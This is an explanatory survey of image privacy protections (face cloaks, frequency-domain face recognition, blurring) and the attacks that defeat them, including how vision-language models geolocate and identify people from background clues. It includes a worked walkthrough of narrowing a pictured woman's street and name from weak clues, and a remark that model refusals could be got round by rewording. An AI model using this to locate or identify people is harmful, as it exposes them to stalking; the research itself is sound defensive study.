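Updating the tool therefore doesn't restore the protection. The updated Fawkes cloak could fool a recogniser when used alone, but when half of a user's photographs had the first cloak and half had the updated one, the same recogniser made errors only 6% of the time. One uncloaked photograph among the cloaked ones also greatly reduced the protection. A company could even use only photographs posted before the first cloaks existed, and most adults with an online history have such photographs.

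The test favoured the company by using neatly aligned photographs of celebrities and having only one person at a time use a cloak. It also counted only the first guess, which helped the user. These conditions don't affect the argument about timing.

Somebody can also change her appearance in front of the camera. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) presents coloured face patterns that made every recogniser tested much less accurate in simulations, with promising results on real people. The wearer can change the pattern after the recognisers change, but everyone in the street can see it.

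### Newer cloaks

Some later tools, such as *Ulixes* (Cilloni, Wang and colleagues, 2022), try to stop a system from matching the cloaked photograph itself, even if the system already has clear, labelled pictures of the person. This would suit the woman if she posted the bakery picture herself. Ulixes takes under three seconds per face on a cheap laptop, whereas LowKey needed 32 seconds per image and Fawkes 54 on a graphics card. But the cloaked photograph still stays fixed after posting, so the timing problem remains.

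Other tools compute one mask for each person and add it to all of that person's photographs. The 2026 paper *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* compares several of these, including an earlier method called AdvCloak. AdvCloak's masks, computed on one face model and tested on six, kept the right name out of first place in about 66% of searches on average and out of the first five in about 55%. The right name still came first in about a third of searches.

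*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) trains the cloak against a simulated opponent that tries to remove it and restore the original photograph. The protection then holds up better against the kinds of restoration tested in the paper. The paper presents this as an extension of personal cloaks and not as a general solution, which seems right, because a future restoration method may work differently from the simulated one.

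### Protecting artists' pictures

Someone can briefly train an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and then produce new ones in the same style. Glaze, by the Chicago group that made Fawkes, adds a cloak meant to prevent this. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Glaze picks a style neither too close to the artist's nor too far from it, makes a version of the picture in that style, and shifts the original towards that version, with a limit on how visible the change can be. Glaze's website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model would take for an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

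According to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025), people had downloaded Glaze and its companion Nightshade more than 8.8 million times. Nightshade is meant to spoil the training of models that use pictures without permission.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested three protection tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on ten artists, half of them historical and half contemporary. For each artist, they trained a generator on 18 protected pictures. Online workers then compared its imitations with those from a generator trained on unprotected pictures, judging both style and quality. Workers would prefer the imitation from protected art half of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked.

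The team tried simple, widely available ways of weakening the protection. With the best single method, workers preferred the imitation made from protected art in a median of over 40% of comparisons for each tool. For Glaze, they did so in 30% of comparisons even when the team made no attempt to get round the protection and only used a different training program from the one in Glaze's own tests. Those tests had implied at most 10%. The workers weren't artists, who might be harder to satisfy, but a customer who can't tell the difference may still buy the imitation.

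The Glaze team confirmed in a reply on its website that the best method greatly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that the method also destroys details of the original, especially in faces, textured art and high-contrast work, so the generator learns a degraded style. Art with smooth, flat colours is more vulnerable. That is plausible, and Hönig and colleagues also found large differences between artists. The Glaze team released version 2.1 in response, but this did not help pictures already online.

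Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, studied this unevenness with 300 artworks, six protection methods and nine strengths. They set a threshold at which human raters judged that about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork received the same method and strength, 17.8% fell short of this threshold by one measure of style, including 48.4% of the hardest quarter. Their tool, PATINA, makes one short trial protection, predicts how well each combination of method and strength would work, and picks the weakest one that should be enough. At the same average visibility, this cut the share that fell short to 3.8% overall and 3.0% in the hardest quarter. PATINA also warns artists when nothing is likely to work, which is needed because few artworks stayed protected at any strength once the imitator applied a strong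 countermeasure.

General-purpose image models have made countermeasures easier still. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...* that such models removed six kinds of protection, including one that guards photographs of faces against deepfakes, without any knowledge of how the protection worked. More capable models were better at removing it. Protections that the team designed specifically to resist this also failed.

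One proposal is to put future protections into low spatial frequencies to make them harder to remove. LowKey's blur term also favours low frequencies for this reason. But people see broad changes in colour and brightness best at a glance, so these protections may also be easier to notice.

### Is an imperfect cloak worth using?

The makers of these tools don't claim that the protection is permanent. Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not believe Fawkes was future-proof. In ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, Shan compares Glaze to a firewall, which people can bypass but which still stops many attacks. In its reply to Hönig, the team makes the same comparison and adds that artists can update the software and treat their pictures again.

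Cloaking a photograph differs from running a firewall in how long the protection must last. A firewall that blocks an attack today has succeeded, even if somebody breaks it next year. But someone who has copied a cloaked photograph can keep it until the cloak can be broken, so the protection has to last as long as the contents matter, which for a face may be decades. An artist may need less time, and so benefit more from temporary protection, if the harm comes mainly from imitations sold this year.

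Making misuse harder, even if it remains possible, is a better argument for artists' tools than for face cloaks. Someone who wants to imitate one illustrator may give up if the first attempt looks bad. A company that collects billions of faces has to adapt only once for all the users of a tool, and it can do so easily. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues kept full accuracy by running their most accurate model first and using a more robust one only when the first gave a low-confidence result, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs. Keeping the software's code secret, as the Glaze team does, slows an opponent down, but anyone can still run the software on their own pictures.

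Cloaks give some protection against scrapers who collect pictures and train an old model without checking the results. But such a scraper may defeat the cloak by accident when updating the model for unrelated reasons. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the model it was designed for, so it protected its users only if the scraper chose that model.

Users might protect themselves better by cooperating. Cilloni and colleagues describe a scheme called FoggySight, in which people upload altered pictures as decoys to protect one another, much as Fawkes's decoy accounts protect a single user. This could help people with few pictures online, perhaps children who have none yet. It doesn't help anyone whose clear, labelled photographs predate the decoys, because a company can match new pictures against those.

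Whether a weak cloak is better than none also depends on what its user would have done without it. The woman outside the bakery might have kept her holiday pictures private, and if she posts them because she trusts Fawkes, she is worse off than if she had never used it. For an illustrator who needs a public portfolio, Glaze has few drawbacks beyond some computing time and some visible marks, as long as it doesn't lead the illustrator to post more. The artist Renato Roldan, who told ABC News about using Glaze before uploading work, still hesitates to update the portfolio as often as before.

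## Removing what people see while keeping what machines need

Suppose the woman outside the bakery logs in to her bank by holding her phone up to her face. The bank's server has to recognise her, but nobody at the bank needs to see her. Researchers in privacy-preserving face recognition want the phone to send something that looks blank to a person but still identifies her to the server's network. From 2022, several teams tried to do this using the difference between human and machine vision. They removed the parts of a face that they thought people see, which are the parts blurring keeps, and trained recognisers on the rest.

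### Sixty-four pictures of one face

These systems use the block discrete cosine transform, the step in JPEG compression that turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 numbers:

C(u, v) = ¼ × a(u) × a(v) × Σ f(x, y) × cos((2x + 1)uπ / 16) × cos((2y + 1)vπ / 16).

Here f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, and the sum runs over the whole block. The numbers u and v, from 0 to 7, set how many half-waves fit across and down the block. The factor a is 1/√2 when its input is 0, and 1 otherwise. C(0, 0) is eight times the block's average brightness, and the other 63 values of C give the strengths of increasingly fine waves. An inverse formula restores the pixels.

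A 2 by 2 block of pixels works the same way and is small enough to calculate by hand. In this example, the pixel values are 104 and 100 in the top row, and 102 and 90 in the bottom row.

- Average: (104 + 100 + 102 + 90) / 2 = 198
- Left minus right: (104 − 100 + 102 − 90) / 2 = 8
- Top minus bottom: (104 + 100 − 102 − 90) / 2 = 6
- Diagonal: (104 − 100 − 102 + 90) / 2 = −4

Adding the four numbers with the right signs and halving the total gives back each pixel. The top left one, for example, is (198 + 8 + 6 − 4) / 2 = 104. If the software sets the 198 to zero before this step, the pixels become 5, 1, 3 and −9, which are the original pixels' differences from the block's average of 99. Added to a mid-grey of 128, they become 133, 129, 131 and 119, and most people would see a plain grey patch, although the bottom right corner is still the darkest.

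After transforming every block, the software collects the numbers for the same wave into one picture, called a channel. The blocks keep their positions, so each of the 64 channels is a small picture laid out like the face. The average-brightness channel has by far the largest values.

### Three ways to hide the face

In *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed only the average-brightness channel from each of the three colour components. That channel held 91.6% of the energy (the average size of the numbers in a channel). Accuracy on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person fell only from 99.68% to 99.48%.

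They then added random noise to the other channels. The noise has a scale of

σ = (largest value − smallest value) / ε,

where ε is the privacy budget for that number. A number that ranges over 40 units gets noise of scale 80 if its budget is 0.5, and of scale 2 if its budget is 20. Training divides a fixed total budget so that the numbers most useful for recognition get less noise.

Ji and colleagues present this as a theoretical guarantee, based on differential privacy. For any two faces, the probability of a given output can differ by at most a factor of e^(εd), where ε is the total budget and d, between 0 and 1, measures how different the faces are. But each face is represented by 112 × 112 × 189, or about 2.4 million, numbers, so an average budget of 0.5 per number makes the total about 1.2 million. Even for two faces with a d of 0.001, the limit is about e^1200, which is too large to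 guarantee any meaningful privacy, so any protection the noise gives has to be shown by experiment.

*DuetFace* (Mi, Huang and colleagues, 2022) splits face recognition between phone and server. The phone keeps the ten strongest channels of each colour component, 30 of 192 in all, and sends the other 162. Without the strongest channels, the server's network focused on the wrong parts of the face, so a small network on the phone makes rough maps of where the facial features are, and the phone sends these too. On a test of matching frontal with profile photographs, the maps raised accuracy from 95.86% to 97.79%, compared with 98.30% with no protection.

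*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components* (Mi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PartialFace, which drops the ten strongest frequency channels, holding at least 95% of the energy, and divides the other 54 into six groups of nine. For each photograph, the phone picks one group at random, arranges its channels in one of six orders and sends only those channels. A network trained on one fixed group lost up to nine percentage points of accuracy because its training data lacked some of the features. Training on all the groups recovered most of that accuracy.

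| | What the phone withholds or changes | Pairs judged correctly | Same-person pairs accepted | Pairs judged correctly from rebuilt faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | nothing | 99.77% | 95.60% | |
| Learnable budgets | average channel, plus noise on the rest | 99.77% | 94.43% | 79.60% |
| DuetFace | 10 strongest channels | 99.82% | 95.30% | 96.52% |
| PartialFace | 10 strongest and 45 others | 99.80% | 94.93% | 65.35% |

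The figures are from the PartialFace paper, and the channel counts are per colour component. The third column of percentages comes from an attack described below, in which guessing would score 50%. "Same-person pairs accepted" is a harder test, with the threshold set so that the system wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. All three systems recognise faces almost as well as the unprotected one.

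### Is the remainder fine or just faint?

The earlier evidence doesn't fit well with either part of the teams' justification for the design, which is that people rely on low frequencies while networks can use high ones. People naming everyday objects relied most on roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, and 56 cycles is the highest frequency that a face image 112 pixels wide can contain. Networks use a much wider band that includes low frequencies, and they can name celebrities from a 14 by 14 grid of blocks.

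The removed channels are also the strongest, and DuetFace and PartialFace choose them by energy. What remains could therefore look blank because its detail is fine or because it is faint. The second explanation seems more likely because all three systems first enlarge the face eightfold, so that the channels come out at the size the recogniser expects. Each block of 8 by 8 pixels then covers about one pixel of the original.

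If three neighbouring pixels have values 90, 100 and 106, and the software enlarges them smoothly with each block centred on its pixel, the average for the middle block is 90/8 + 3 × 100/4 + 106/8 = 99.5. The first wave across the block depends only on the difference between the neighbours, 106 − 90 = 16. The third wave depends on the same difference and gives the same picture at about a tenth of the strength. Other alignments mix the numbers differently, but enlarging a photograph can't create detail that wasn't there. A "high-frequency" channel in these systems is therefore mostly a faint map of how brightness changes from one pixel to the next, which includes the outline of the jaw as well as the eyelashes.

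This also explains why removing the average channel affects the recogniser so little. Anyone who knows all the differences between neighbouring pixels can add them up and recover the picture, apart from its overall brightness.

Stretching the contrast should therefore bring back some of what people can't see. In the block worked by hand, multiplying the remaining differences by ten gives 178, 138, 158 and 38 on the same grey background, a pattern people would easily see. Any photo editor can do this, and with PartialFace a viewer could stretch the nine channels one at a time without knowing their order. The result would look more like an embossed drawing than a photograph, and only an experiment with viewers could show whether the woman's friend would recognise her in it. Stretching would help much less with learnable budgets, because it also amplifies the noise.

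The three teams judged visibility from sample pictures, which is a weak test. The DuetFace paper describes the features left after removing enough channels as indistinguishable, but the PartialFace paper, which has the same lead author, says the face is still quite clearly visible in DuetFace's images.

### Rebuilding the face

A person at the bank who can't see the face could still train a network to restore it, as attackers do with masked faces. The protection software runs on every customer's phone, so that person could easily make pairs of clear and protected pictures to train on.

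Results on how well a system resists reconstruction have depended heavily on who ran the test. When the DuetFace team rebuilt faces from the channels that the server receives, a standard recogniser judged 52% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. When the PartialFace team rebuilt faces from DuetFace, the figure was 96.5%. In 2024, Jin, Wang and colleagues also found in *FaceObfuscator* that neither DuetFace nor learnable budgets could withstand a reconstruction network trained on their protected pictures.

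PartialFace did better in its own test, and its successor, MinusFace, seemed to do better still. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how MinusFace has a network redraw the face and subtracts the copy from the original. It then shuffles the 192 channels of the remainder into a random order and turns them back into an image. A reconstruction network trained on 1.3 million photographs produced only a blur.

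Guo, Qian and colleagues (*FaceLinkGen*, 2026) repeated these attacks with a better-trained network. They changed the method that adjusts the weights and added normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces that Face++ matched to the person in the original photograph.

| | PartialFace | MinusFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
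| Reconstruction network, original training | 0.8% | 0.0% | |
| Reconstruction network, better training | 100.0% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Copying a recogniser, then drawing a face | 99.4% | 98.0% | 81.0% |

The earlier tests had only measured protection against a weak attacker. Randomness didn't protect PartialFace or MinusFace either, and there was little reason to expect it to. The server's recogniser has to work with every random choice without being given the one the phone made, and a reconstruction network can learn to do the same.

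*DecoyFace* (2026) instead replaces the information needed for reconstruction with another person's, so an attacker gets a realistic picture of the wrong person. This works against an ordinary reconstruction network, as the 1.4% shows.

The attack in the last row doesn't try to restore the photograph. Guo and colleagues start with two copies of a face recogniser. The teacher, t, receives the clear photograph x and gives its usual list of numbers. The student, s, receives only the protected version P(x) and learns to give the same list, by reducing

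loss = 1 − cos(s(P(x)), t(x)),

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. An image generator called Arc2Face then draws a face from the student's list. The picture is new, with its own pose and expression, but it usually shows the right person. DecoyFace had no public code, so the team rebuilt it from the paper and came close to the published results.

Guo and colleagues also compared the rebuilt faces with a different photograph of the same person, which is a harder test than matching them to the photographs they came from. Amazon's service accepted 89.0% of the rebuilt faces as matches when the originals were protected by PartialFace, 78.4% with MinusFace and 41.9% with DecoyFace. Without protection, it accepted 92.6%, so DecoyFace removes some of the information about identity, or at least makes it harder to extract. The team used commercial services as stand-ins for human judgment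 and did not ask people whether they recognised anyone.

An attacker may be able to rebuild a face without the protected image, using a leaked database of the lists of numbers that the server computes from such images. The PartialFace paper dismissed this risk because faces rebuilt from its lists were very blurred. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to translate the lists into the form that a newer image generator uses. On average, four other recognisers accepted the resulting faces 84% of the time for both learnable budgets and PartialFace, and 68% of the time for MinusFace. For faces rebuilt from the lists of two unprotected recognisers, the rates were 84% and 77%. The threshold was lenient, allowing one false match in 100, but on the same test the protected systems did little or no better than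 the unprotected ones.

The attack in *Validating Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition under a Minimum Assumption* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) needs even less. The attacker poses as a customer, submits generated faces and sees only the similarity scores, then keeps adjusting the highest-scoring faces to raise their scores. This takes thousands of queries, which a bank could notice and limit, whereas training a reconstruction network takes millions of protected pictures.

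### Recognisable means identifiable

These attacks succeed because the server needs the information that the protection is supposed to hide. To tell the woman from other customers, the server must receive whatever distinguishes her face from theirs, and a generator trained on faces can fill in the rest. Guo and colleagues also predicted gender correctly from the protected versions 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 94% from clear photographs.

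Newer designs continue to adjust what each frequency band reveals. *FaceObfuscator* picks its output for each face at random from a set of candidates, and has protected the data of more than 100,000 people at a university. *Frequency-domain Manipulation for Face Obfuscation* alters the bands separately to resist reconstruction. Guo and colleagues tested neither, so they haven't shown that either fails. They recommend adding a secret key that the attacker doesn't have, or having the server compute on encrypted data. Jin and colleagues say encryption makes computation at least 1,000 times slower, while Guo and colleagues cite a system that processes a pair of faces in 2.83 milliseconds.

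Removing the visible part of a face is useful against a casual viewer, such as an employee who opens the wrong folder. But someone who steals the bank's files and has its software can find the woman's image without rebuilding any faces, by putting a photograph of her through the same process and looking for the closest match. EU data protection law defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and an apparently blank image that a server can match to her account fits that definition.

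## What vision-language models infer from the rest of the picture

Suppose the passer-by covers the woman's face with a black rectangle before posting the picture. Her scarf, the paper bag, the bakery and the street are still visible. Machines can now use such details as people do, and they seem to be better than most people at naming places from them.

### Recognising somebody without a face

In *Faceless Person Recognition*, Oh et al. (2016) tested how well software could name people in Flickr albums after a black box had covered their heads. The system learned from about ten tagged photographs of each person and combined network features from the head, the body and the whole scene. When the tagged and untagged photographs came from the same events, it named 91.5% of people with visible heads and 80.9% of people with covered ones. When they came from different days, it named 47.4% and 14.7%.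 Always guessing the most frequently photographed person would have scored about 1% for the same-event photographs and 5% for the different-day ones.

Much of the 80.9% probably came from clothes, since people rarely change during a wedding or a conference. The full system also compared untagged photographs with one another, so a clear face in one picture could help name someone wearing the same jacket in another. Covering a person's head in one picture therefore protects them less if friends post other pictures from the same day.

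Newer systems can put such clues into words. Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Clues*, asked a vision-language model to list the visible characteristics that could be used to identify a pedestrian again, and to arrange them in a small graph of items and attributes. Combining these graphs with ordinary image features improved the matching of people across cameras when they trained the system on pictures taken outside a supermarket and tested it on pictures from a university campus. The graphs also show which clue identified a person. Changing clothes may no longer prevent identification, since *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) mentions methods that match people by pose even when their clothing is different.

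### How weak clues add up

In the bakery picture, a model could use the surroundings to infer a place and then a name. Suppose the visible part of the shop sign reads "ckerei", which fits the German word for bakery. The pedestrian crossing in front of the shop is yellow, as crossings are in Switzerland, while those in Germany and Austria are white. Vines grow on a slope behind the roofs, and the bakery window reflects a tram in Zurich's blue and white.

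None of these clues identifies the street, but each removes most of the remaining candidates. If the clues are independent,

candidates left = N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

where N is the number of places to begin with and each f is the share that fits one clue. Suppose there are 60,000 bakeries to choose from. If one in 4 fits the sign, one in 15 of those the crossing, one in 20 the vines and one in 10 the tram, five are left. A model that can search the web could compare the brick wall with street photographs of all five.

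The woman's coat is open, and her work tunic has the logo of a dental clinic. If the clinic's website shows 30 members of staff and three have her build and hair colour, the model can narrow her name to three possibilities. A publicly posted holiday photo of one of them in the ribbed scarf would narrow it to one.

Hiding a single clue undoes only one of these steps. Without the vines, 100 bakeries are left, all in Zurich. In practice, clues also overlap, so each one narrows the location less than the multiplication suggests. A single misleading clue, such as a German bakery in London, can lead the model to the wrong country.

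Vision-language models often write out a chain like this when asked to explain a guess, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model might have recognised the street from a similar photograph in its training data and then listed the vines as a reason.

### How often models find the place

In February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International and three universities published *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report on the ability of vision-language models to work out where a photo was taken. The research project behind it had tested 25 models. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team removed all location data from the image files, asked each model for a country, city, neighbourhood, exact place and coordinates, and measured how far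 each guess was from the true position.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was best at locating pictures. It placed 61% within one kilometre on a collection made to resemble social media posts, and 23% and 19% on two collections of ordinary Flickr photographs. On 500 street views from around the world, many of them rural, it placed only 11.6% within 100 kilometres. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36% of the pictures resembling social media posts within one kilometre.

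Grainge and colleagues suggest that models are better at recognising places where people gather than places in general. But about 85% of the pictures in the social media collection contain text, so legible signs could explain much of the difference. The collection has 1,000 pictures, but all 25 models' scores are whole percentages, which suggests that the team tested only 100 pictures. In that case, the 61% could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and it differs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60% by one picture.

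Refusals complicate the comparison between models. OpenAI's o3 gave no usable answer for a third of the pictures and o4-mini for 61%, often because they declined to help. Yet o3 had the highest average accuracy for naming the city (41%) and the country (78%). On DoxBench, another test with users' photographs, o3 found the right metropolitan area 99% of the time, with a median error of 5.46 kilometres, according to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*. The median error was 1.09 kilometres with web search and a zoom tool, on a subset of pictures of people at private homes. The two figures come from different sets of pictures, so they don't show how much the tools helped.

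There is less evidence on how people compare with these models. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which o3 was much more accurate than people without special expertise at locating 50 private selfies. Experienced investigators might do as well, but they need time for each picture, while a model can process all the pictures in an account in minutes.

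### Linking details to one person

Revealing a location does more harm when somebody can attach it to a name. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in more than 50 models, covering 36 kinds of private information, including medical records, bank details and home addresses. To avoid exposing real people, the researchers invented 40 individuals, each with ten images and a written description. Some tasks measure perception, such as spotting a name or copying out a card number. Others measure reasoning, such as deciding whether two pictures show the same person, or getting from a face to a location and then to an identity. The questions are in English and Chinese, and a refusal counts as a failure.

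Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model, had the highest reasoning score, 0.87 out of 1. Models with far fewer weights did almost as well, and the 4B version also scored 0.87. Perception scores were lower, and the highest was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.58. Sun and colleagues conclude that the risk to individuals comes mainly from the models' reasoning rather than their perception.

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. The perception tasks use stricter measures, such as copying text exactly or drawing a box round the right area, so 0.87 and 0.58 are not on the same scale. The team also defines the risk as minimal unless the model links the information to a particular person, which makes linking the main risk by definition. Better evidence comes from prompting the same model to reason more. Asking models to identify the relevant details and connect them step by step raised Llama 4's reasoning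 score from 0.85 to 0.91 and Qwen3-VL's from 0.86 to 0.93. Reasoning therefore helps, but these models already did well without the extra instructions.

Refusals hid much of what some models could do. GPT-5 scored 0.46 overall because it refused 45% of the questions, but it got 91% of the others right. A low score may therefore reflect a safety rule that rewording the question could get round. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 refused 68% of questions and scored 0.10. Refusals can't fully explain that score, since it still answered about a third.

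Real photographs are messier than these profiles, because the team deliberately linked the profile images through names, faces and fingerprints. The test shows that models can make such connections when they exist, but not how often they exist in ordinary accounts.

### Blurring the objects that give something away

In *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether blurring or covering revealing surroundings keeps a model from inferring personal information. They used 736 pictures of 11 well-known landmarks, made a blurred and a masked version of each, and asked a model eight personal questions about every version, such as where the picture was taken and what job the person in it has.

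They scored each answer for leakage, P, from 0 to 1 according to how much personal information it contained, and calculated

privacy gain = P(original answer) − P(new answer).

Usefulness was measured as the cosine similarity between the two answers, after software had turned each into a list of numbers. After blurring, 90% of answers had a leakage of at most 10%, compared with 86% after masking. The average similarity to the original answers was 75% after blurring and 74% after masking.

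These figures are weak evidence about the bakery picture. Several of the questions concern a person's job, gender or marital status, and a picture of a landmark would reveal little about those even without blur. The usefulness score also rises with the leakage that blurring should prevent. If the model still gives the right city after blurring, its answer stays similar to the original and counts as useful. Location questions kept the most usefulness, which Chaudhari and colleagues see as a sign that context still leaks. They also tested only LLaVA-1.5, an open model much weaker than the online services in the paper's title.

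A stronger model is less affected by blurring. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) blurred all the text that a detector could find in 500 street pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2% of the originals to within half a kilometre, and 37.6% of the blurred versions. The detector may have missed some signs, but the result suggests that architecture, street layout and other clues were enough for most of the pictures that the model could locate.

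### Finding the clues, changing them and checking again

Jin, Li and Sun's tool VeilLens uses one vision-language model to protect a picture from other such models. The user first chooses how much the picture may reveal, for example the region but not the city. GPT-5 then lists the clues in the original that support a more precise guess, with a description, a risk level and a reason for each. One clue in the paper is a medieval-looking stone gate with a round arch, which matches the Sterntor in Bonn.

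Other software has to find the clue in the picture and outline its pixels. Short, specific phrases such as "city gate with dark stone arch" led to the right object 89% of the time, compared with 64% for single labels such as "building". The user sees each outlined clue with the reason and accepts or rejects the change. An image generator then repaints the accepted areas, using an estimate of the scene's depth to keep the layout.

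GPT-5 next examines the whole edited picture. If it can still infer too much, VeilLens temporarily covers the areas already treated, so that the model is less likely to keep returning to the most obvious clues, and asks it for more. In the main experiments, VeilLens ran this check at most twice.

The location test used 500 dashboard-camera pictures from 18 European cities. The table shows the share of the pictures that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of four attacking models, placed within each distance of their true location.

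| | Within 0.5 km | Within 10 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 40.2% | 74.4% | 87.2% |
| Text blurred | 37.6% | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| GeoShield | 25.2% | 49.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 17.4% | 38.2% | 50.4% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% | 36.4% | 52.8% |

The figures are from Jin and colleagues. GeoShield adds a computed pattern to the whole picture, much as a cloak does. GPT-Image-2 is a general image generator that the team told to hide the location. It came close to VeilLens at every distance, and the gap at half a kilometre is only 14 pictures, which could be chance. But it altered 99.8% of the pixels, compared with 19.7% for VeilLens.

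The VeilLens team aimed to hide the city where each picture was taken, and counted any guess within 10 kilometres as a failure. By that standard, protection failed for 36.4% of the pictures. On 100 pictures, repeated checking reduced the share that the attacker placed within 10 kilometres from 52% to 29% after one round, 19% after two and 15% after three. The remaining clues were often spread over large structures such as building fronts and road layouts, which are hard to repaint without changing what the picture shows.

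The street pictures come from Cityscapes, a public collection that researchers have used since 2016, so the attacking models may have seen some of them in training. Gemini 3 Flash placed 41.6% of the original Cityscapes pictures within half a kilometre of their true location, but only 14.5% of 200 more varied pictures from cities around the world. VeilLens reduced that 14.5% to 4.5%, and reduced the share of the varied pictures placed within 10 kilometres from 55.5% to 30.0%, so protection again hid the street much better than the city.

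The team also tested VeilLens on 500 photographs with many kinds of private content, from faces to combinations of minor details. An attacking model rated each picture's privacy risk from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the average fell from 0.314 to 0.161 (48.7%), and it fell by almost as much with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the 273 pictures with the most serious content, it fell from 0.52 to 0.25. These ratings measure severity, so halving the average doesn't mean that half as many people could be identified.

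A test on social relationships is harder to interpret. Four models correctly identified how two people in a picture were related, for example as friends, relatives or colleagues, about 70% of the time. After VeilLens altered only the faces, their accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. Always answering "no relationship" would have scored about 21%, so the models may often have declined to answer, or the score may have left out some pairs.

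In the user study, 25 people looked at eight examples, mostly of locations. For each, they saw the original picture, the protected version, the inferences from both and an explanation of each change. They preferred the protected picture in 106 of 150 responses about sharing (70.7%), and 13 of the 25 rated their willingness to use the tool at 6 or 7 out of 7. However, they had just read what could be inferred from the original, which probably made the protected version more attractive to them than it would be to someone in a hurry to post.

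VeilLens also needs access to the unprotected photograph. By default it sends the picture to OpenAI, so the woman would have to share her location with one company to hide it from others. The team suggests running a model on the user's own equipment instead. The tool can then remove only the clues that this model detects, and an attacker may have a better model.

### What people think is private

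VeilLens lets users reject changes, which works only if they can judge what is revealing. People seem to look for different things than a model would use. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Akcay, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people how comfortable they would be, from 1 to 5, sharing generated pictures of somebody in a café or an office. A face alone averaged 3.13. Adding medicine to the scene lowered this to 1.65, while a landmark or a tattoo made no significant difference. On a paper document, an address or a signature lowered comfort sharply.

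Of these additions, the landmark would be the most useful to a model trying to find the place. Participants became more cautious when a landmark and a tattoo appeared together, and their ratings fell by an average of 0.66 points. This figure is less reliable because only participants who had ranked one of the two as the least worrying object rated the pair. It does suggest that people sometimes notice a combination even if they ignore its parts.

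People also misjudge how much a picture violates their own privacy preferences. In *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2017) asked people how comfortable they would be as the subject of various photographs, and later how much revealing the same kind of information would violate their privacy. People underrated the risk in family photographs and pictures of cars with visible number plates. They overrated it in some pictures showing a name or birthplace, possibly because these were often official documents. A network trained to predict each person's preferences matched them more closely than the person's ratings of the photographs did.

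That study produced VISPR, a set of 22,167 pictures labeled for 68 kinds of private content, and many later tests treat its labels as the correct answers. *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared VISPR's human labels with those of three small open models on 8,000 of the pictures. The models marked private content as present more often than the annotators had. To see which labels were right, the team checked 50 disputed pictures for each of the five kinds of content on which the models agreed most with one another.

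The models were right in 64% of the disputed pictures for age group and 70% for the presence of spectators. They were right in only 18% for gender and 22% for hair colour, mainly because they had labelled statues, dolls and drawings as people. The annotators' mistakes are understandable, since one person labelled each picture and had to choose from about a hundred labels. Anyone who scores a privacy tool against VISPR's labels will therefore count some correct warnings as false alarms.

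## Designing and testing a protection for both audiences

Before choosing a method, someone who wants to protect a picture needs to decide what to hide and from whom. *Image Privacy Protection* (Wen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes content that people can see, content that only machines can detect, and content that somebody can infer by combining the picture with other data. In the bakery picture, anyone can see the woman's face, but finding her name also requires the dental clinic's website.

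### Five observers

*Visual Content Privacy Protection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts protections by whether the opponent is a person, a machine or both. It helps to divide opponents further by the information they have, which matters as much as how they see. A stranger has only the picture, while an acquaintance also remembers the person. An off-the-shelf model is used unmodified, while an adapted model has been trained on pictures with the same protection. A future model will be able to process any copy that survives.

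Erasing a number plate hides it from both people and machines. Zhao and colleagues give this example and think that protections against people tend to work against machines too. However, the experiments on retrained networks show that blur and pixelation that work against people often fail against machines.

A stranger may also have a device that recognizes faces. In June 2026, Quintin wrote in *Move Fast, Surveil Things* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had confirmed a report of face recognition code in the app for Meta's smart glasses. The code's presence doesn't prove that wearers can use it, but anyone designing a protection now should assume that a passer-by can run a face search.

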